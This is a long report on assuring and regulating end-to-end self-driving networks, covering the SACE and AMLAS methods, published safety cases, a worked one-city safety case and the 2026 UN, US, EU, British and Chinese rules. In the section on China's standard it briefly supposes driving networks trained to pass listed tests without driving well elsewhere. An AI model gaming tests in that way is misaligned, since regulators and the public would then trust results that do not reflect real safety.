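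Suppose a developer permits one dangerous left turn in ten million. For a modular car, engineers can give each component a share of this risk and test it against that share. With a single network, the developer has to test the whole turn, which by the rule of three takes 30 million turns without a dangerous one.

In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) attribute part of the problem to a "semantic gap" between what people want from a system and what they have specified. They turn known weaknesses of AI into requirements that are either met or not. For a driverless train, for example, a general worry about robustness becomes requirements for conditions such as fog and heavy rain. They also warn that a threshold for one component can create false confidence if its effect on the whole system is unclear. Whole-car tests avoid that problem, which is an advantage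 for end-to-end developers.

### SACE and the whole vehicle

Researchers at the University of York have published two linked methods, one for a whole autonomous system and one for a learned component within it. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, which has eight stages, from defining the operating conditions to verifying the finished system.

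SACE defines a hazardous scenario by what the car is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it takes. For example, the car is waiting to turn left, a van is close, and the car turns. A mistaken belief about the van is a possible cause of the hazard but not part of the definition, so the definition also works for a controller that never outputs a list of vehicles.

To find these scenarios, engineers tabulate whether the van is there, whether the system has registered it, and whether the car turns or waits, which gives eight combinations. For a controller that goes directly from pixels to steering, they can't record whether the system registered the van, so only four combinations remain. They can still identify the dangerous one, in which the van is there and the car turns, but not whether the network missed the van or detected it and turned anyway. These faults probably need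 different repairs.

Engineers then break the safety requirements down level by level. At each level, they can support a requirement with evidence, break it down further, or do both. The example in the guidance divides a car into sensing, control and actuation, then divides control into parts that include localisation. But Hawkins and colleagues don't prescribe the number of levels, so a developer could stop at "the network turns images into a trajectory" and provide all the evidence at that level. The method therefore allows an end-to-end controller, but it doesn't reduce the amount of whole-car evidence required.

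SACE also covers failures that the design introduces. In one example, a shuttle's cameras work badly in strong, low sunlight, so it may drive too close to a footpath. Engineers can change the design or define a reduced operating domain, which is a narrower set of conditions in which the vehicle can operate after a failure. A shuttle that loses its long-range sensors, for instance, may continue at low speed. A camera-only car could do the same in glare if it can detect the glare in time.

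### AMLAS for a stop-sign detector

The York method for learned components is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains its six stages using a detector that finds stop signs in camera images. The thresholds in this example are illustrative.

The first stage sets the requirements for the detector. The detector must find any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 m of the sign, place it within 1.2 m of its true position, and report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames. At 30 mph and ten frames a second, the car takes about 60 frames over that distance, so the detector may miss the sign in three of them. Testers have to check the 95% requirement for each sign separately, because a detector that found 19 signs in every frame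 and never found a twentieth behind a branch would also average 95%.

The limit on false signs makes sense only because other software combines the frames. At ten frames a second, a 1% error rate means a false sign every ten seconds on average, and a car that braked for each one would be dangerous.

In the second stage, engineers translate these needs into a score they can measure on images. Paterson and colleagues use mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes. They require a score of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog, glare and poor light, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. The engineers also have to show that a detector with this score meets the original requirements.

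In the third stage, developers need images of every combination of conditions that can occur. The example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare and three each of lighting, obstruction and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. The example dataset comes from Germany, so developers must remove signs that British roads don't have. They also add synthetic images because the dataset has too little heavy rain, and they set aside verification data that the development team does not use.

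In the fourth stage, training, developers record their choices, train many candidate networks, and choose the one that best balances missed signs against false detections. In the fifth, verification, testers run the chosen network on the reserved images, including difficult combinations such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. They also increase the fog until the score falls below 0.90, and compare that level with the fog they expect the car to encounter.

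The last stage is deployment. The car's computer may need a compressed network with less precise weights, so engineers repeat the tests on that computer. They then monitor the detector in use and plan what the car should do if it no longer meets its requirements.

### The same stages for an end-to-end controller

Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning for perception and prediction. Applying it to a network that drives the whole car shows which of its stages depend on that focus.

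| AMLAS stage | Stop-sign detector | End-to-end controller | Does the stage still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Find stop signs in time | Drive safely in the ODD | Yes, but it doesn't narrow the task |
| 2. Requirements | Minimum score on labelled images | No accepted score for a single steering command | No |
| 3. Data | Signs in every combination of conditions | Human drives, plus recoveries from the network's own mistakes | Partly |
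| 4. Training | Recorded choices and several candidates | The same | Yes |
| 5. Verification | Reserved images | Closed-loop drives | Not with recorded images alone |
| 6. Deployment | Retest on the car's computer and monitor detections | Retest and monitor the whole car | Retesting works, but monitoring needs a separate reference |

The main problem is in the second stage. Testers can label whether an image contains a stop sign and count errors. But a left turn may have several safe answers, such as going now or waiting for the next gap, and whether a slightly wrong steering command matters depends on what the controller does next. Requirements for an end-to-end controller therefore have to describe the drive as a whole, for example that the car never enters the oncoming lane when a van could reach it.

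According to Paterson and colleagues, Festor and others applied AMLAS to a reinforcement learning system that recommends treatment for sepsis. The first two stages were a significant challenge, and clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe. They derived requirements, so the method can be extended to learned decisions, but the work depends heavily on people who know the task.

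The third and fifth stages, data management and verification, do not work for a driving controller because its actions change the images it later receives. A dataset for a sign detector is balanced if it has equal numbers of each type of sign, but nobody knows what would make a driving dataset balanced. In verification, AMLAS already includes a claim that the test platform represents the real one. This claim is fairly modest for a detector tested on real photographs, but most of the verification depends on it when a controller is tested in a simulator.

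### Warwick's case for Wayve

In October 2025, Chen and colleagues at the University of Warwick and Wayve published part of a safety case for AV2.0, Wayve's end-to-end driving system. They begin with the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe and replace it with the claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements. They add a side claim that those requirements are complete and correct.

They then divide up the development process instead of the network. Its three phases (requirements, testing and operation after release) contain 15 stages, such as test planning. Each stage has claims about its people, tools, methods, materials and organisation, and each of these claims has a further claim about how developers checked it. The full case would have at least 150 parts.

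This avoids the problem of missing components, but it makes the safety case depend mostly on the side claim. If the requirements don't cover a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, the car may hit one even if the developers complete every stage correctly.

The tables published by Wayve and Warwick fill in three of 15 worksheets and list 41 items of evidence. Seventeen of these are the résumés of people involved in testing, and the rest are documents such as requirement lists, change logs and descriptions of monitoring methods. The tables contain no crash rates, detection distances or test results, though Wayve may have these. They also have no column for defeaters, although defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0. Chen and colleagues accept that their checks are qualitative and not sufficient for complex evidence.

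### RAISE and the refusal of instructions

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents the RAISE method and applies it to SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives with a camera in CARLA and can follow natural-language instructions. The researchers were concerned that a passenger might tell such a car to reverse when somebody is behind it.

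One paper lists nine situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing, and considers what would happen if the car obeyed a dangerous instruction in each. It also extends the usual hazard analysis to safe instructions that the car should follow. It derives two reusable argument structures from this analysis, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones.

The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but Yu and colleagues develop only the two branches about instructions in detail. Another goal, that the model processes camera information properly, would matter far more on a real road. Yu and colleagues draw their evidence from the hazard analysis and existing material about SimLingo, and they report no new driving tests. They justify accepting safe instructions partly by the need to avoid penalty points, which matter in the simulator but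 are a poor substitute for a safety goal. They present this as an initial approach and leave a fuller framework to later work.

RAISE is still relevant to mapless cars, because "turn left" from the navigation software is an instruction. If a position error makes that instruction arrive one junction early, and turning there would take the car the wrong way down a one-way street, the car has to refuse. A safety case for a mapless car needs a claim about refusing such instructions, and the rejection pattern would be a sensible starting point.

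### Should end-to-end learning be in scope at all?

In a report they prepared in 2022, Simon Burton, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, and John McDermid, of York, considered machine learning only for specific tasks in a well-defined context. They left out end-to-end learning and wrote that its use would raise issues that need "significantly more research and public debate". They limited their proposals in this way without arguing that nobody could ever show an end-to-end system to be safe.

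Their analysis does explain the caution. They distinguish uncertainty about what safe behaviour is, about how the system will perform, and about whether the safety argument is valid. A network that learns the whole task from recordings increases the first kind of uncertainty, because developers never write down most of the intended behaviour. It also increases the third, because the argument has fewer intermediate claims for an assessor to check.

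The same report contains a good argument for judging the whole system. Burton and McDermid define a complex system as one whose behaviour people could not predict just from knowing its parts and their interactions. If a self-driving car fits that definition, showing that each component meets its requirements is not enough, even for a modular car. SACE similarly states its top-level requirements as behaviour observable from outside the vehicle. Werling and colleagues find that their statistical methods largely apply whatever the underlying technology, but they call for extra care with learned systems that may overfit their training data. Guan and colleagues add that developers can put runtime checks around a learned planner without abandoning end-to-end learning, though they concede that the public evidence is still mostly benchmark results.

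Whole-system evidence is convincing for failures that happen often enough to be counted, but much weaker for rare ones. A modular case has an advantage for rare failures, though a smaller one than it first appears, because its calculations rely on components being independent. Excluding end-to-end learning was reasonable for a report in 2022, but companies now carry passengers in cars that use it, and assessors need a way to judge those cars.

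### A skeleton for one city

The example in this section is a driverless car with cameras all round, a navigation route, coarse satellite positioning and no HD map. Its operational design domain (ODD) is one city, at up to 50 km/h and without snow. The car is 1.9 m wide and 4.7 m long. The narrowest lanes are 3 m wide, and the tightest bend has a radius of 20 m. The top claim of the safety case is that the car is involved in no more injury crashes per kilometre than human drivers in the same city. This threshold is a choice, and a regulator might demand a stricter one.

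One branch of the case is the claim "the car stays in its lane without a computed pose". The table shows four others.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Threshold | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car turns left only when the gap is long enough | Closed-loop simulation and track tests with oncoming drivers who speed up | The car clears the lane before a van accelerating at 2 m/s² could arrive | Real drivers behave differently from simulated ones |
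| It stops for red lights and pedestrians | Approaches at a steady speed, with late signal changes and pedestrians who hesitate | None that covers every kind of pedestrian | The network relies on a cue that happened to accompany the hazard in tests |
| Injury crashes are no more frequent than with human drivers | Driving in the city | About 1.3 million km without one | Safety drivers prevented the crashes |
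| Each new software version is at least as safe | The same tests for both versions, with a comparison of every result | No unexplained new failure | The tests omit a situation that the update made worse |

The lane claim needs a limit on how far the car may stray. On a straight street, the car has (3.0 − 1.9)/2 = 0.55 m to spare on each side. On the tightest bend, it has 0.49 m, using the geometry from Reid and colleagues. Because there is no pose error to allow for, testers can compare the car's total deviation directly with the limit.

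Measuring that deviation requires an accurate pose. Test cars can get one from lidar and a surveyed map, as long as the controller receives neither. If this reference pose is accurate to 5 cm, the limits fall to 0.50 m and 0.44 m.

The case also needs a limit on how often the car may leave its lane unintentionally. Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles is about 2.3 per million km. Suppose the developer allows lane departures to cause injury crashes at a tenth of that rate, and one unintended departure in ten leads to an injury crash. The car may then leave its lane 2.3 times per million km. To demonstrate this, the cars would have to drive 1.3 million km with no unintended departures, which would take 100 cars about 64 days at 200 km a day each. If half of all departures led to injury crashes, the demonstration would take five times as long.

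That test is achievable only because the target is modest. Showing that a system meets Reid and colleagues' limit for localisation, one failure per billion miles, would require three billion miles without a failure. Road tests can therefore support the claim that the car leaves its lane rarely enough to match human injury rates, but not a claim at the level that Reid and colleagues derived from fatal crashes.

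| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Threshold | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car keeps within its lane on ordinary streets | Measured deviation on public roads | 0.55 m on straights and 0.49 m on the tightest bend, less the measurement error; at most 2.3 departures per million km | Safety drivers correct the steering before the car crosses the line |
| It finds the lane where markings are worn, hidden or new | Drives in districts left out of training, and on streets before and after roadworks | The same limits | The network recalls the old layout |
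| It recovers from a disturbance | Track and simulator runs that start off-centre | From 0.3 m off-centre and pointing one degree outwards at 50 km/h, it turns back within one second | Simulated images are less realistic away from the recorded path |
| A wrong position fix does not take it out of its lane | False positions and mistimed turn instructions | No departure with position errors of up to 26 m | The test errors are simpler than real ones |
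| It slows down before it loses sight of the lane | Measured visibility in glare, rain and darkness and with dirty lenses | At least 31 m of visible lane at 50 km/h | The monitor and the controller use the same cameras |

The recovery limit comes from the car's sideways speed. At 50 km/h, a heading error of one degree moves the car outwards at 0.24 m/s, so a car already 0.3 m off-centre uses up the remaining 0.25 m in about one second. The 26 m is the average horizontal protection level from the dense part of Hong Kong, and a city with lower buildings could justify a smaller figure. The 31 m is the stopping distance from 50 km/h with a half-second delay and braking at 4 m/s².

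The hardest defeater to refute is probably that the controller has memorised the streets. If the city has 3,000 km of streets, the test cars would drive each one about 430 times on average. This is excellent evidence about those streets as they were during the test, and one reason to limit the first case to a single city. It is much weaker evidence about how the controller will drive after a road crew moves a lane. The developer should therefore report departures on recently changed streets separately, even though 1.3 million km of ordinary driving may include very few such streets.

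Safety drivers can hide departures from the test record. If they take over whenever the car drifts 0.4 m from the centre, the record will show no departures. Testers can count every such intervention as a departure, which is conservative, or reconstruct it in a simulator to find out whether the car would have recovered, but then the claim depends on the simulator.

A runtime monitor could support the last sub-claim, but the case has to include the monitor's failures. *Argus* (2025) describes a monitor that takes control from an end-to-end planner when it detects a hazard, and that prevented up to 64% of safety violations in tests with three planners. If a controller left its lane ten times per million km and a monitor prevented 64% of those departures, 3.6 per million km would remain, above the limit of 2.3. Bounds like those of Ghalan and colleagues could add evidence about steering in fog,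 but only if the network is small enough to verify.

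## What do regulators require before such a car is allowed on public roads?

In most of Europe, the developer of that one-city car would have to submit its safety case to a government authority and wait for approval. In the United States, the developer would certify the car itself, meet any conditions the state sets, and answer to the federal regulator later if the car seemed defective. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules, WP.29, adopted requirements for automated driving that countries can use under either system.

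### One set of requirements in two legal forms

WP.29 adopted two documents because its members belong to two different treaties (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). UN Regulation No. 185 is binding in places where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. An approval from one country is valid in the others. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, which each decide how much of it to write into national law.

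Regulation No. 185 will enter into force at about the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of countries object. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives them six months to do so. No authority can approve a car under the regulation until it is in force. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month.

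### What the manufacturer has to show

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft GTR by the law firm Sidley, describes the main duties. A manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout a vehicle's life. Auditors from inside and outside the company check this system periodically. The manufacturer must also write a safety case showing that the car poses no unreasonable risk, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. It must show that its simulation tools are credible and explain their limits. Authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

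The requirements for the driving itself are mostly qualitative. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and later monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reproduces the session report containing his remarks on its page *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

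The car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Under proposed wording for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, this is a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and no method would count as better than another.

A competent and careful driver is a stricter comparison than the average driver used in the one-city safety case, because the average includes drunk drivers. If such a driver has half as many injury crashes per km, the car would need to drive about 2.6 million km without an injury crash, instead of 1.3 million. But the manufacturer proposes this figure of one half, and another manufacturer could argue for two thirds. An authority that accepted both arguments would be approving cars to different standards.

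The draft also sets no minimum distance at which a car must detect a pedestrian in glare or fog. In a 2024 survey by the consumer group Consumer Reports (2026), 59% of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles and another 20% somewhat supported one. Such a test isn't necessarily easy to design, but an authority could check a stated detection distance more easily than a general claim that the car detects relevant objects.

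### Recording and reporting

Each car must carry a data recorder that stores safety-related information in a standard format, so investigators can read it. In May 2026, the drafting group proposed that the recorder keep images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). The group's parent working party adopted a revised version.

Seven seconds of images may be enough to show what happened but not why the network acted as it did. In Elluswamy's example, Tesla's network uses thirty seconds of images from seven cameras. Investigators who wanted to rerun that network on the moment before a crash would have less than a quarter of the images it had used, and would have to get the rest from the manufacturer, if those images still existed.

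Sandhu and colleagues list the events that manufacturers must report after the cars go into service, including collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and driving outside the ODD. Manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where the rules require it, and submit safety data every year. These reports could be better than the American crash reports, which lack mileage, but only if the annual data let an authority calculate incident rates.

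Some of these reports depend on the car detecting its own failure. If fog is outside the ODD and the car does not detect the fog, its log may not show that it left the ODD. A report is also required when a car fails to reach a "mitigated risk condition", meaning a stable stop. But according to an April proposal from the engineering body SAE, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, no report is required when a car does stop but in an unsafe place. A car standing in a live lane in fog could therefore go unreported until another vehicle hit it.

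According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of its October paper, the European Commission used a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to look for measurements that could reveal danger before a crash. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This result is promising, but a network that turns images directly into steering doesn't output this distance, so its developer would have to add a detector or radar to measure it.

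### Can a car without a map qualify?

Sidley found that the draft GTR mandates no particular technology. Siddartha Khastgir, whose research group contributed to the rules, also calls them technology neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A mapless end-to-end controller is therefore eligible for approval, and its manufacturer does not have to report pose error or maintain an HD map.

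Some duties still require the car to know roughly where it is. The manufacturer has to define the ODD's geographic limits. If the ODD is a whole city, a satellite fix that is 26 m out is accurate enough except near the boundary. But if the ODD covers local streets and excludes a motorway 20 m from one of them, the same fix is not accurate enough to show which road the car is on, so the network would have to recognise the motorway from its camera images.

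The rules cover the driving task, which excludes choosing a destination and planning a route, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company Autocrypt. This suits a mapless car, which usually gets its route from separate navigation software. But the controller must still obey traffic law when that software gives it a wrong instruction.

The first UN rules that allow these controllers are technology-neutral and contain no specific method for assessing them, a practical problem that Japan pointed out in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of its paper, Japan acknowledges that end-to-end systems depend less on HD maps and can respond flexibly to traffic. But it also raises concerns about limited visibility into how they reach decisions, and the difficulty of reproducing their behaviour and finding the root cause of an accident. Japan wants regulators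 to identify the issues first, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules.

### What the rules make of machine learning

The rules assume that the network will not learn while the car is in use, according to Sandhu and colleagues. Developers can still retrain it at their own premises. Under a UN paper on AI, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a retrained system counts as a new version and needs fresh verification, validation and assessment before the manufacturer sends it to the cars as a controlled software update. This is sensible because retraining can fix some failures and introduce others, but it does not settle how much of the old version's mileage may count towards the new safety case.

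The Netherlands has proposed a different emphasis, in which an authority would assess a manufacturer's "AI management system", meaning its procedures for handling data, developing and testing models, and controlling changes. One stated benefit is that authorities would not need to re-approve each model update. That would save a lot of work for companies that retrain often. But a company can follow good procedures and still release a network that has become worse at stopping for cyclists, so the plan would need a strong requirement to compare the old and new versions.

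WP.29 received proposed official guidance on both UN documents for consideration in November and may adopt it in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026)). The contents listed by GlobalAutoRegs include driving performance, test environments, safety cases and monitoring, but no separate chapter on machine learning. A different UN group is drafting a reference document on AI. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group's agenda includes traceability, assurance arguments and treating training data as part of a safety-relevant design.

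A second phase of work on the rules has begun, with final draft amendments due by January 2029, according to a request summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The international motoring federation FIA fairly argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the current rules are a beginning and should not be taken as definitive validation of the technology.

### Self-certification in the United States

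American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors. No federal standard covers the driving software. States control licensing and traffic law, and may require a permit to test or deploy a driverless car. According to slides from NHTSA, a company needs a federal exemption to operate a non-compliant vehicle commercially.

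The GTR will not change this by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of a GTR, and must notify WP.29 if it decides it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text. One obstacle is that federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, and a duty to present a convincing argument is neither.

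NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management systems. The public can comment until 31 July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand the agency's authority over automated vehicles and replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework.

NHTSA is auditing Tesla's self-certification of an estimated 1,000 Cybercabs, which have no mirrors and no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. Tesla certified that the car meets all applicable standards, and NHTSA wants to know how far that certification depended on Tesla's own judgement that certain standards do not apply. If NHTSA rejects Tesla's reasoning, the company may have to change the cars or seek an exemption. Even if NHTSA accepts it, the agency will have made no finding about whether the network can drive safely.

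NHTSA's defects office handles questions about how the cars drive. In October 2025, the office opened an investigation into reports that supervised FSD had run red lights and driven into opposing lanes. A year later, it took up a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner supplied three videos, and the file lists no crashes or injuries. NHTSA is still deciding whether to investigate, so the allegation remains unproven.

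School zones are hard for a car without a detailed map, because the lower speed limit often applies only at certain hours or while a light is flashing. A map can supply the zone's location and hours, but without one the network has to read the sign and determine whether the limit is active.

Under this approach, the regulator usually learns about a fault after it has caused harm. In July 2026, more than two and a half years after the fatal crash in Arizona, NHTSA asked Tesla for its detection distances in fog and glare. A European authority could demand the same figures before approving a driverless car, but it would have to do so on its own initiative because the UN rules don't set detection distances for those conditions.

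### European rules for automated driving and driver assistance

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Authorities assess whether the manufacturer's safety concept covers the relevant traffic scenarios and whether its virtual test tools give valid results. Manufacturers must also report data from cars in use. The European Commission amended these rules in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*. Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to incorporate Regulation No. 185 soon.

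Supervised systems fall under a separate UN Regulation, No. 171, which leaves the driver responsible for the car at all times. The regulation allows for the possibility that such a system "may not be capable of recognizing certain environmental conditions". So under the European rules, a failure to detect fog, which NHTSA is investigating as a possible defect, is an expected limitation that the driver should handle. The driver therefore needs to know about the limitation, and the car needs to keep the driver attentive.

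A manufacturer whose technology does not fit the existing rules can apply for an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law. It must explain the conflict, describe the effects on safety, and present test results showing that the car is at least as safe as the ordinary rules require. A national authority can then grant provisional approval for its own territory. Other member states may accept that approval while the EU decides whether to authorise full approval.

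Tesla pursued approval of supervised FSD through the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW. European drivers were using the software by April 2026, the first month in EVWire's mileage figures. The public evidence is mainly Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, which compares collisions and emergency braking. Tesla calculates these figures from its own logs, and outsiders can't repeat the calculation or check which journeys were easy. The figures may support approval of a supervised system, but not of a driverless one.

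### Britain's permit and the London service

Since 15 May 2026, companies have been able to apply for a permit to run automated passenger services in Britain, including trials without a driver. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency runs the scheme. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that Uber and Wayve did not use the scheme when they began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September. Transport for London licensed their cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver must sit in the driver's seat, be ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the whole journey.

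Wayve (2026) describes the rides as supervised. The cars can go anywhere in London except the airports, and passengers can switch to an ordinary car before theirs arrives. London is a demanding area for a mapless system, and the service should produce useful evidence about driving on unfamiliar and changing streets if Wayve publishes how often its drivers intervene.

Popa argues that the service has a driver for a legal rather than a technical reason. Its private hire licence does require one, but that doesn't explain why the companies chose this licence when the permit route was open. When Popa wrote, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. The launch is therefore little evidence of whether Wayve's network could drive safely alone, and the private hire licence is not an official judgement that it could.

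### China's mandatory standard

China helped lead the drafting of the GTR. In late June 2026, its industry ministry said it was speeding up work on mandatory national standards that will build on the GTR, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The standards will add more detailed technical requirements for cars that sometimes need a human to take over and for those that don't. The ministry also plans stricter rules on training and informing users.

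More detail could make the Chinese standard easier to test against, because a manufacturer either meets a stated limit or fails it. But developers might train their networks to pass the listed tests without making them drive well elsewhere, much as some planners that do well on benchmarks drive badly on new roads.

| Place | Who decides whether a driverless car may operate | Position in early December 2026 |
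|---|---|---|
| EU | A national authority approves the vehicle type | EU rules in force; UN Regulation No. 185 due at the end of January 2027 |
| United States | The manufacturer certifies the vehicle, and a state may require a permit | No federal standard for the driving software |
| Britain | A government agency grants a permit for passenger services | Scheme open since May; London's first service uses a different licence |
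| China | The government admits vehicle models | Mandatory standard still in preparation at the last official report, in June |

### How much can an approval body check?

The manufacturer holds nearly everything an authority would want to examine, including the training data, the network's weights, the simulator and the driving logs. The authority can read the safety case, audit the company and test a car. Britain has pointed out that Regulation No. 185 contains some requirements with no instructions for assessing them, and some assessments that match no requirement.

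Suppose an authority drives the car through 300 left turns of its own choosing, and all are safe. By the rule of three, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such turns are dangerous. A test of this size would expose a badly flawed controller, but showing with the same confidence that fewer than one turn in ten million is dangerous would take 30 million safe turns.

The authority can also audit the developer's simulations by rerunning a random sample. If the developer has misreported a fraction *f* of the results, the chance that *n* reruns reveal at least one of them is

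1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With *n* = 300 and *f* = 1%, the chance is 95%. If the developer has left out only 100 crashes in a million runs, the chance falls to 3%. Even a perfect match would show only that the developer reported its results honestly, because the reruns use the same simulator and would reproduce any error in how it renders glare or simulates other drivers.

A better check is to have the developer submit predictions before the track tests. The authority could choose 50 manoeuvres, collect the developer's simulation results for them, and then drive them on a track. The developer could not adjust the simulator afterwards to fit the track results. This would only work for situations that people can stage safely, but it would provide evidence about the simulator that the developer had not selected.

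The authority should also test on streets that the network has not trained on, because there is evidence that networks memorise places. To identify these streets, it would need the developer's records of where the training data came from. If it doesn't trust those records, it could choose junctions that roadworks have just changed, where a memorised layout would be wrong.

Access to the weights would give the authority only limited help. It could use a digital fingerprint of the weights to confirm, without reading them, that the cars on sale run the network it tested. To search for failures itself, it would also need a realistic simulator, a lot of computing power and staff who know how to use both. Even with full access, it could not prove that a production network is safe using current verification tools.

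Access may be even harder when one company supplies the network and another builds the car, as with Wayve and Nissan. Britain has considered approving the driving system as a separate unit, so that its supplier would not need a new assessment for every model. According to the same British paper, companies might withhold information from each other and legal responsibility could become unclear. The network would still need testing in each vehicle, because how it drives depends on the car's cameras, brakes and steering.

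Mutual recognition makes each approval more consequential, because a manufacturer can apply in one country and sell the approved car in many. The European Commission has proposed harmonising the audits of safety management systems and introducing an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such failures are a particular danger when every car runs the same network.

An authority that cannot rule out a rare fault can still limit how many cars have it. Suppose a network has one dangerous failure per 10 million km, each car drives 200 km a day, and it takes 30 days after the first failure to find the cause and stop the fleet. In that time, a fleet of 10,000 cars would cover 60 million km and have about six more failures. A fleet of 100 cars would cover 600,000 km and probably have none. The UN rules already require manufacturers to be able to disable the system remotely,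 so the delay depends mainly on how quickly somebody recognises the failure.
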